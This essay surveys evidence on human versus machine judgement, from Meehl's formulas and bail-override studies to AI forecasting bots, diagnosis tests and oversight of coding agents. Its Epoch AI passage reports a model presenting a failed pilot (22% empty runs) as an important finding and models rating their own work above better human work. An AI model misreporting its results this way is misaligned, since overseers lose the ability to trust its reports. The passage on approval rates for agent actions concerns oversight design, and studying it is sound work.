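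In November OpenAI proved that no method of matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 2.25. Researchers had worked on the question for almost six decades, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*, a Romanian news report on a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the Unique Games proof came with a Lean version, and Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI also formalised the exponent result in Lean. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the October manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof.

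### What people still have to check

Lean can establish that a theorem follows from its definitions. Someone still has to confirm that the theorem and the definitions express what their author meant, which is easy to get wrong. Lean's natural numbers stop at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and its main library defines any number divided by zero as 0. An author who forgets these conventions may prove something true but irrelevant. A theorem can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. Every conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean will correctly accept the proof.

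For the Unique Games Conjecture, a reader has to check that the formal definitions of the game and of computational hardness match the ones researchers use. For matrix multiplication, the lower bound has to cover every method of the relevant kind, since a bound on a narrower class would be a much weaker result.

thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, gave the same warning in August about ten earlier results. OpenAI's model had found the arguments and then written the Lean versions as well, so a reader could not assume that an independent person had compared the two.

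A written proof can differ from its computer-checked version, as happened with OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came out on 8 September with a version in Lean. A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem by a different argument, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The theorem therefore probably holds, but anyone who reads the paper to understand the checked proof will find a different argument.

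Statements are much shorter than proofs, so people have far less to check than referees once did. The Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's Claude in November, is about 17.4 million lines long. To know what it proves, a reader needs only the theorem and the definitions behind it, but understanding why the theorem is true could take years. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in October complained that the laboratories were flooding the field with papers that people can barely read.

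### Formulas against clinicians

The only way to test a formula that predicts whether patients will recover is to wait and see whether they do, because no software can check predictions about people the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early tests in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). The book compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the information in their head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines it. Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the people or more accurate. He counted ties in the formula's favour, because a clerk can apply a formula cheaply and leave the clinician free for treatment.

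Kahneman describes a typical study of this kind in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Counsellors predicted the grades of first-year college students after interviewing each for 45 minutes. They also had the students' school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors.

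Meehl separated collecting information from combining it, and the comparison between people and formulas is about combining it. A formula can use a person's judgement as an input, such as a nurse's rating of how agitated a patient seems. Evidence that people combine information badly therefore does not show that they have nothing to contribute.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies comparing people's predictions with those of formulas, on subjects such as diagnosis, criminal reoffending and success at work. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and people did substantially better in between 6% (eight studies) and 16%. In most of the others there was little difference.

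The average advantage of fixed rules was modest, but it hardly varied with the type of task or the judges' experience. People did worse relative to the rules when the information included an interview, which counts against the common belief that meeting someone is the best way to judge them. This is good support for a weaker form of the premise that a fixed rule lowers error, namely that it often does and seldom raises error by much.

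### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

The psychologist Robyn Dawes explained in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) why some formulas do well even though nobody has worked out the best way to weight the information.

One such formula is a model of the judge. A researcher records a judge's predictions for many cases, then finds the weighted sum of the information that best reproduces them. Although the researcher never uses the true outcomes to build the formula, it tends to predict those outcomes better than the judge does.

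An even cruder method puts all the measurements on the same scale and adds them with equal weights. A person only has to decide which measurements to include and whether a high value of each is good or bad. Dawes compared the methods by how well their predictions correlated with the outcomes, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
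|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the fitted ones in the last two rows. When there are few past cases, fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the sample.

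The success of the copied judge has a short explanation. Write each judgement as J = M + e, where M is the model's prediction and e is whatever the judge adds on that occasion because of mood, fatigue or a passing impression. If e has nothing to do with the outcome Y, or with M, then:

correlation(J, Y) = correlation(M, Y) × correlation(J, M)

The judge's correlation with the model measures how consistently the judge follows their own policy, and it is below 1 for anyone who is not perfectly consistent. If that correlation is 0.66 and the model's correlation with the outcome is 0.50, the judge's correlation with the outcome is 0.33, the product of the two. The model is more accurate because it removes the noise in the judge's decisions.

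The model's advantage depends on e, the judge's departures from their usual policy, being uninformative. If the judge departs from the policy because they have noticed something real, e contains information that the model lacks, and the judge may predict better than the model. In Dawes's examples, e evidently contained little useful information.

Dawes thought people were good at choosing what to measure and at knowing whether a higher value was better or worse, but bad at combining the measurements. All his formulas depended on someone making those choices first, and he did not conclude that experts were unnecessary.

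### Scatter in an insurance company

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) shows how inconsistent professional judgement can be. The authors ran a noise audit at an insurance company, using cases its executives had written. Underwriters set a premium for each case, and claims adjusters estimated what a claim would cost.

The difference between two people's answers was measured as a percentage of their average. Executives expected about 10%, but the median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for adjusters. If one underwriter in a typical pair asked for $9,500, the other would ask for about $16,700, whereas the executives expected about $10,500. When 828 executives from a range of industries were later asked how much difference they would expect, their median guess was also 10%.

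Customers had no way of knowing this, since each normally saw only one quote. The company had apparently not noticed either, because its underwriters rarely priced the same case twice. The audit did not include a machine, but it shows that managers can misjudge their staff's consistency by a factor of five, which makes Brandwine's complaint about inconsistency hard to dismiss.

### Forecasting in 2026

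The kind of formula Meehl studied handles one type of case, using a few numbers. The bots that now compete with human forecasters run on large language models, read the news, and answer questions on almost any subject.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between these bots and ten of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros. In spring 2026 the two sides had 99 questions in common, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. Nobody knew the answers yet, so no bot could have learned them in training. The organisers also hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. They picked the ten best bots using a separate set of questions and combined each side's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions.

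The bot team scored −1.25 points per question against the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. It had scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. On this logarithmic scale, a score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means the bots gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and −1.25 means about 1% lower.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap was 0.26 points by summer, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). As Metaculus pointed out in the spring, a result like this does not prove a tie, because a small difference in either direction would also fit the data.

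The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots won, they tended to win by more. Individually, the Pros were further ahead, and nine of the ten beat every bot, compared with only four in the summer. A team that combined the forecasts of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 because the weaker bots worsened the median. Averaging works best when the members are about equally good, as in the earlier arithmetic on panels of judges.

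Machines do slightly better in other contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI models with people who have outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

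Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, treats tournament placings like these as less stringent than a head-to-head test. The forecaster used to think that tacit knowledge of how things tend to go would keep people ahead, but now thinks it matters less. On this account, people often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take them a week, and a machine that can do the analysis in half an hour has less need of that shortcut.

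### Diagnosis

In medicine the machine's lead can look much larger. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with a short description of a patient. The system then had to ask questions and order tests, and a second program released only the findings it asked for. The system paid a notional price for each test and could commit to a diagnosis whenever it was ready.

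Working alone, the system reached the right diagnosis in about 80% of cases, and in 85.5% when the researchers set it up for accuracy regardless of cost. Twenty-one British and American physicians who worked through some of the same cases averaged 20% and spent more on tests.

The physicians had to work without colleagues, search engines or reference books, which doctors would usually consult about a baffling case. They were generalists, while many of the cases would normally go to a specialist. The journal also chooses cases because they are puzzling, whereas most patients in an ordinary clinic have minor complaints, and doctors there have to avoid ordering unnecessary tests such as biopsies. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about hard diagnostic puzzles than about routine practice.

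Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues answered part of this objection in *Superhuman Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician*, first released in 2024. A later version added real patients from a Boston emergency department, and the model again made better diagnoses than attending physicians. But it worked from notes written by the department's staff, who had already examined the patients and decided what to record. This is the division of labour Meehl described.

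### Epoch AI's own jobs

The research group Epoch AI has tried to get closer to ordinary work by giving models the tasks its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October 2026 round covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague, and only a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over.

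The two best models averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style to follow.

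OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities. A program that checked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, so catching the mistake required someone to ask whether the number meant anything.

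In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the newer models tested in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also tended to rank their own output above better work by people, which is a reason to doubt any plan to have them check themselves.

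Nothing passed, partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. It had dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the remaining ones will always make the models look inadequate. The people who set the standard were also judging models that could take over their own jobs.

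### What the organisers settle in advance

Before any of these contests can start, someone has to choose the question, what information the contestants may use, and how to score the answers.

| Contest | Question | Information | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Which move? | The whole position | Win, draw or loss |
| Student grades | What will this student's grades be? | School record and tests, plus an interview for the counsellors | The actual grades |
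| Metaculus | Will a stated event happen by a stated date? | Anything a contestant can find | The probability given to what happened |
| Microsoft's diagnosis test | What is wrong with this patient? | Findings released on request | Agreement with the published diagnosis |
| Epoch AI | A task that staff wrote | Files and tools | The staff's list of requirements |

The rules of chess permanently fix the task and what counts as success. In the other contests, people have to decide these things each time, and the score doesn't measure that work. At an insurance company, somebody has to notice that a new kind of risk needs a price before a person or a formula can assess a case. The forecasting site Metaculus has to word its questions so precisely that nobody can dispute the result, whereas a manager usually starts with a vague worry.

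The choice of score also determines which contests are possible. Researchers can compare people and machines at predicting whether an offender will reoffend but, if Solove and Matsumi are right, not at sentencing. Machines' long winning record therefore comes from tasks with an agreed score, and it would be a mistake to assume that it extends to tasks without one.

The machines did worst on Epoch's tasks, which were the least tightly specified in the table. That fits the idea that people's advantage lies in deciding what a task requires. But this evidence comes from only a handful of tasks at one organisation, and the better model already scores above 80%.

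### The broken leg

Limiting the information a person sees can also remove their best chance of beating the machine. In Meehl's example, a sociologist's equation gives a 0.90 probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible sociologist would abandon the equation's prediction, because the new fact is decisive and the equation doesn't account for it.

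Adding a variable for broken legs would fix this case, but next time the professor may have a sick child or a flooded basement. Each such event is too rare to appear in the data used to derive a formula, but together they may be fairly common. The research on formulas contains no stronger argument than this for letting a person overrule one. In the model of the judge, the fracture is a case where e contains real information.

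Meehl thought cases that justify overriding a formula were much rarer than clinicians believed. A broken leg is easy to verify, and almost everyone agrees that it makes an evening out unlikely. A therapist's feeling that a patient is different from the others is hard to verify, and there is less agreement about what it implies. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* and found that people who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, and so make more predictions worse than they correct.

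For example, suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right, and that two of its 20 mistakes are genuine broken legs. A person spots both and reverses those predictions, but also reverses eight ordinary ones. The formula would have been right in six or seven of those eight, so the total falls from 80 to about 77. With the same two corrections, reversing more than about three ordinary predictions would leave the person less accurate than the formula alone.

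The answer changes if missing a broken leg does far more harm than a false alarm. Stopping a dangerous prescription may be worth several unnecessary calls from a doctor to the pharmacy. The answer also changes if overrides can be limited to facts that another person could confirm, such as a fracture, and not hunches.

Meehl's example assumed a machine that could use only the variables in its equation, which is no longer a safe assumption. Telling the Future reports that, for one Metaculus Cup question, Preseen's agent monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. A system like that can take the broken leg into account if the doctor mentions it in writing. A person has an advantage when nobody has written the fact down, or when it is on a web page that these agents still can't open.

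## Experiments and records of people checking and overruling machines

In most workplaces, the machine answers first and a person decides whether to accept its answer. If the person corrected only the machine's mistakes, the pair would do better than either alone. Researchers have run more than a hundred experiments to test whether this happens, and courts and employers have records of what happened when their staff overruled a formula.

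### People and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They began with 5,126 papers and kept 74, which described 106 experiments. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many tested several versions, so there were 370 results in total.

Some experiments scored accuracy and others scored error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' g:

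g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The effect size g also includes a slight correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the combination scored 2.3 points lower.

| Results included | Combination compared with | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
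| All | Better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | Better of the two alone | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | Better of the two alone | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People stronger than AI | Better of the two alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than people | Better of the two alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People clearly did better with AI than without it. But on average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone, so an organisation that cared only about the measured score should usually have used the better one alone. This comparison sets a demanding standard, since an organisation may not know in advance which one is better.

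The results behind the average also varied widely, and about 98% of that variation came from differences between the experiments rather than from chance. In one set of experiments, people used the same kind of AI advice to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

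People overruling the AI introduced four more errors than they fixed for every 100 hotel reviews, but fixed 17 more than they introduced for every 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. If that is right, then as AI improves, more tasks will fall into the last row of the first table, where a person with the final say makes the result worse.

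The finding about creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, is much weaker. It rests on only 34 results and its confidence interval includes zero, although the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant. Researchers had heavily studied the effects of showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, but neither made a significant difference.

The experiments end in mid-2023, before most of today's AI systems existed. A more recent review, *Man and Machine* by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), covers criminal courts, where the tools are mostly simple formulas. It found that the tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions and that judges often override them.

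### Outcomes that nobody sees

Researchers know the right answer to every case in a laboratory experiment, but a court's decision can prevent them from learning it. If a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime or missed a hearing if released. Employers likewise never learn how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

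Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 commit crimes. An algorithm would also release 80, including 70 whom the judge released and 10 whom the judge detained. If 10 of those 70 offended, the algorithm's total would be between 10 and 20, depending on how many of the 10 detained defendants would have offended. The algorithm could therefore do better or much worse than the judge.

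The judge may have detained the ten because of something missing from their records, so they might not have behaved like released defendants with similar records. A researcher trying to find out whether judges use such information well therefore can't assume that the two groups would have behaved alike.

### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) worked around the problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, which covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

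The court assigned cases almost at random among the judges on a given shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. This allowed Angelova and colleagues to estimate the missing outcomes:

1. Take all defendants whose risk scores are below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, find what share of this group the judge released, and how many of those released went on to offend or miss a hearing.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. This estimates what would happen if the court released everyone below the cutoff, as the algorithm would.
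4. Choose the cutoff at which the algorithm releases as many people as a particular judge does, and compare the two.

The last step separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does, but prefers to release more people, counts as equally skilled.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them. The results also depend on extending the line correctly. Without that step, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what is assumed about the detained defendants.

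The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. Angelova and colleagues tested this by modelling each group's decisions from the information in the algorithm, much as Dawes had built models of judges. The skilled judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the less skilled judges did worse than theirs. In Dawes's terms, the skilled judges' departures from their usual policy contained real information, while those of the less skilled judges were mostly noise.

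In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

Both groups had access to much the same extra information. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included details the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness. So a judge has to know which of these details matter, not just have access to them.

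### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that seems to contradict these results. Judges chose between cash bail, which a defendant must pay to get out, and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In 1,891 cases, the researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the recommendation of a widely used formula, the Public Safety Assessment.

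The counts in an earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), show how often the judge disagreed with the formula.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and formula agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Formula wanted cash bail, judge did not | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge wanted cash bail, formula did not | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to follow it but did not significantly change how often the judge decided wrongly. A decision counted as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed one.

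Randomisation solves half of the selective labels problem here. Defendants who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond count as observed successes if they got one and unobserved mistakes if they had to post cash bail. Randomisation makes the total share of these defendants the same in both groups, apart from chance. So if showing the recommendation raises observed successes by three percentage points, it must lower unobserved mistakes by three.

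The formula was never used alone to decide bail for any group of defendants, so its performance without a judge can only be estimated as a range. That range was narrow enough to show that the formula would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, but would not have missed significantly more or fewer future offenders. The judge was clearly better overall if an unnecessary cash bail is counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. With equal weights, the comparison was inconclusive. Llama 3, an open-weight AI model from 2024 given the same inputs as the formula, was also harsher than the judge.

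The two bail studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same number of people, so they tested how well each ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the formula with the threshold its designers chose, which was stricter than the judge's. A formula can rank people well and still be too harsh, which officials could fix by moving the threshold. The Wisconsin results are also interim, cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and come from one county.

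### Hiring, sales forecasts and shop stock

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Once the test was in use, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires.

The main measure was how long workers stayed, because turnover was expensive. The median worker left after 99 days, and much of that time was spent in paid training. In the latest version of the paper, introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%. The increase was about 15% in an earlier version, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

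Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each better-rated applicant a manager passed over when hiring someone. If five greens and two yellows apply and the manager hires one of each, the yellow was hired over four greens, which makes four exceptions. The maximum would be ten, from hiring both yellows, so this manager's exception rate is 40%. The average rate was 22%.

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those hires should have stayed longer. Among the firms that recorded output per hour, exceptions were not associated with higher output, which is evidence against the possibility that managers were choosing more productive workers who happened to leave earlier.

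The data include hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow-rated applicant after every green-rated one had declined would seem to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to adjust for this. Their result is about managers who make many exceptions, and it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake.

Sales forecasts mostly avoid the selective labels problem, because the company sees what it sold whichever forecast it used. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where planners could adjust the computer's figure. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which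 suggests planners were too optimistic.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing, for which the tool had less historical data.

### When overrides help

These results fit the broken-leg argument fairly well. Overrides did best where the person probably knew something the machine did not. A planner who makes a large change to a forecast often has a specific reason, such as a promotion or a lost customer, whereas a small change may be little more than tinkering. A merchant may know why a new part is selling before there are enough sales for a formula to detect a trend.

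People can also notice when a machine has gone wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline with the help of a risk score. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could check the score against the call and the family's records.

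But discretion also allows prejudice. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a risk tool meant to reform bail in Kentucky widened racial disparities in release, because judges ignored its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

A firm or court could use this evidence to restrict overrides without abolishing them. It could require anyone who overrides the model to state a fact that the model lacks, then record how those cases turn out. Over time, it would learn which kinds of fact justify an override and which people use overrides well.

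### Watching a machine that rarely fails

So far the people have been making an active decision. Many overseers instead spend hours watching a machine that is almost always right.

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank clock face in small jumps, once a second, and volunteers had to press a key whenever it made an occasional double jump. Mackworth reported in 1948 that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour of a two-hour watch. The decline largely disappeared when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest, or when somebody told them after each double jump whether they had caught it.

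Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while watching an automatic system that was meant to deal with engine faults but sometimes failed to. When the system's reliability stayed constant, volunteers caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes, they caught about 80%. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the system caught nearly all of its failures.

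Psychologists call this failure to check complacency. Automation bias is the related tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to ignore a machine's good advice, often after seeing it make a mistake.

People may follow a machine's recommendation because it protects them from blame, even when they have read the whole file carefully. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40%. Albright suggests that judges worried less about being blamed for a mistake if the algorithm had recommended the same decision.

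Automation bias does not appear everywhere. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of it among judges, and the influence of a sentencing tool in Virginia fell over time.

Most experiments would not detect gradual changes like these. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice. Only 51 took account of how users might change as they got used to the tool. Wang and Baiocchi split a tool's effect at any given time into two parts:

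effect after long use = effect on a first-time user + effect of habituation

Suppose a warning system helps new users catch eight more errors in every 100, but habituation later makes them miss ten more. Experienced users then catch two fewer than they would without the system. A short trial would suggest that the system works, and a trial that averaged over the whole period might show no effect. Wang and Baiocchi propose starting and stopping the tool at different times for different users, to separate the initial benefit from the effect of habituation. The same design would show whether people get worse at the task when they lose the tool.

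### Approving what AI agents do

Records from coding agents offer some evidence on Brandwine's complaint about tired approvers, which is a claim about habituation. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code asks its user before it runs many commands or changes files. The company reported in early 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

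If 93% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user should approve 93% of them, so a 93% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. To measure attention, a company would have to insert some harmful requests and count how many of them users approve.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising it. Many had apparently moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. The figures don't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

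A sensible person might stop reading an agent's requests because finding a harmful one takes so long. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read properly. The user would spend more than eight hours reading for each harmful request. If the agent asked only about the riskiest 5% of actions, and these included all the harmful ones, this would fall to 25 minutes.

### Weak people or a badly designed task?

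This evidence could mean that people are poor supervisors and organisations should stop relying on them. It could also mean that designers automate everything they can and leave people with the part they do worst, waiting for a rare failure.

The vigilance experiments support the second reading. Similar volunteers did well or badly depending on rest, feedback and whether they had other work to do, all of which a designer can change. The override studies are harder to explain this way. Bail judges and hiring managers were making the central decision in their jobs, rather than monitoring a dial, and had extra information. Most of the judges and many of the managers still made results worse when they overrode the machine.

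In more than 95% of the systems in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned some parts of the task to people and others to the AI in advance. They showed a small average gain, but with so few results it could easily be chance.

Another arrangement keeps the person from seeing the machine's answer. A person and a machine each decide the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without knowing who said what. For a question with two possible answers, and errors that are unrelated, this beats the machine alone when:

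h ÷ (1 − h) > √(a ÷ (1 − a))

Here h is each person's accuracy and a is the machine's. If the machine is right 90% of the time, each person has to be right more than 75% of the time. If the machine is right 99% of the time, each person has to be right more than about 91% of the time. People can therefore improve on a considerably more accurate machine, because two of them are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

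As with panels of judges, the benefit shrinks or disappears if everyone finds the same cases hard. The arrangement also requires someone to judge every case from scratch, which is expensive and would be unworkable for an agent that makes 200 requests a day. People who are barely better than chance, like those who judged the hotel reviews, would still make the result worse.

Each reading is right about part of the evidence. Better design can keep people attentive and make use of their independent judgement where they have some skill, but it can't make an override accurate when the person has no relevant information that the machine lacks.

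### Rules that require a person

More than 40 government policies in the United States require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, according to *Humans in the Loop*, by the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023). Such rules usually assume that the person will catch the machine's errors.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the policy researcher Ben Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They are bad at judging the quality of an algorithm's output, and American judges have often detained people whom an algorithm recommended releasing. Green also argues that the policies do harm even when nobody overrides anything, because an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm on the grounds that a person is supposedly checking it, then blame that person when it goes wrong. He would instead make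 agencies show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) call the reassuring use of the phrase "human in the loop" *Humanwashing*, after greenwashing. They argue that the phrase obscures what the person does and whether it has any effect.

Green's first objection is a little too sweeping, since the best bail judges and the hotline staff did catch errors. But these examples support the remedy, because only measurement could have shown that the oversight worked.

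Crootof and colleagues criticise lawmakers for falling into what they call the MABA-MABA trap, after the common name for lists like Fitts's of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm is bad at something, such as handling unusual cases, and add a person who is supposed to be good at it. They forget that working with the machine changes what the person can do. A doctor who would notice an odd symptom in a consultation may miss it when clicking through a hundred alerts.

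They also point out that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. Among the others are:

- keeping the system running when the machine fails
- giving reasons for a decision
- treating the affected person with dignity
- taking responsibility
- slowing the process down
- protecting somebody's job

Nearly all the studies above measure accuracy, so they provide little evidence about other reasons for involving a person. A prisoner may reasonably want a parole board to hear the case even if a formula predicts reoffending better. Someone whose role is to slow the process down may succeed without catching any errors. But a person who is made responsible for an outcome without the time or authority to change it mainly protects whoever would otherwise be blamed.

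Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what role the person is meant to play and then regulate the whole system. They cite railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators already consider equipment, staff and organisation together. If the person's role is to catch errors, that would mean setting limits on how many cases they handle, what information they see and how long they work without a break, and testing how many errors they catch.

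## Field studies of how work is done

Experiments on overrides isolate a single decision, such as whether to follow a bail recommendation. Researchers who watch people at work can also see what happens around those decisions, including small fixes that nobody records because nothing went wrong. The strongest claims in favour of human variability rest mainly on this kind of research. The best-known early example comes from British coal mines.

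### Coal teams and the longwall

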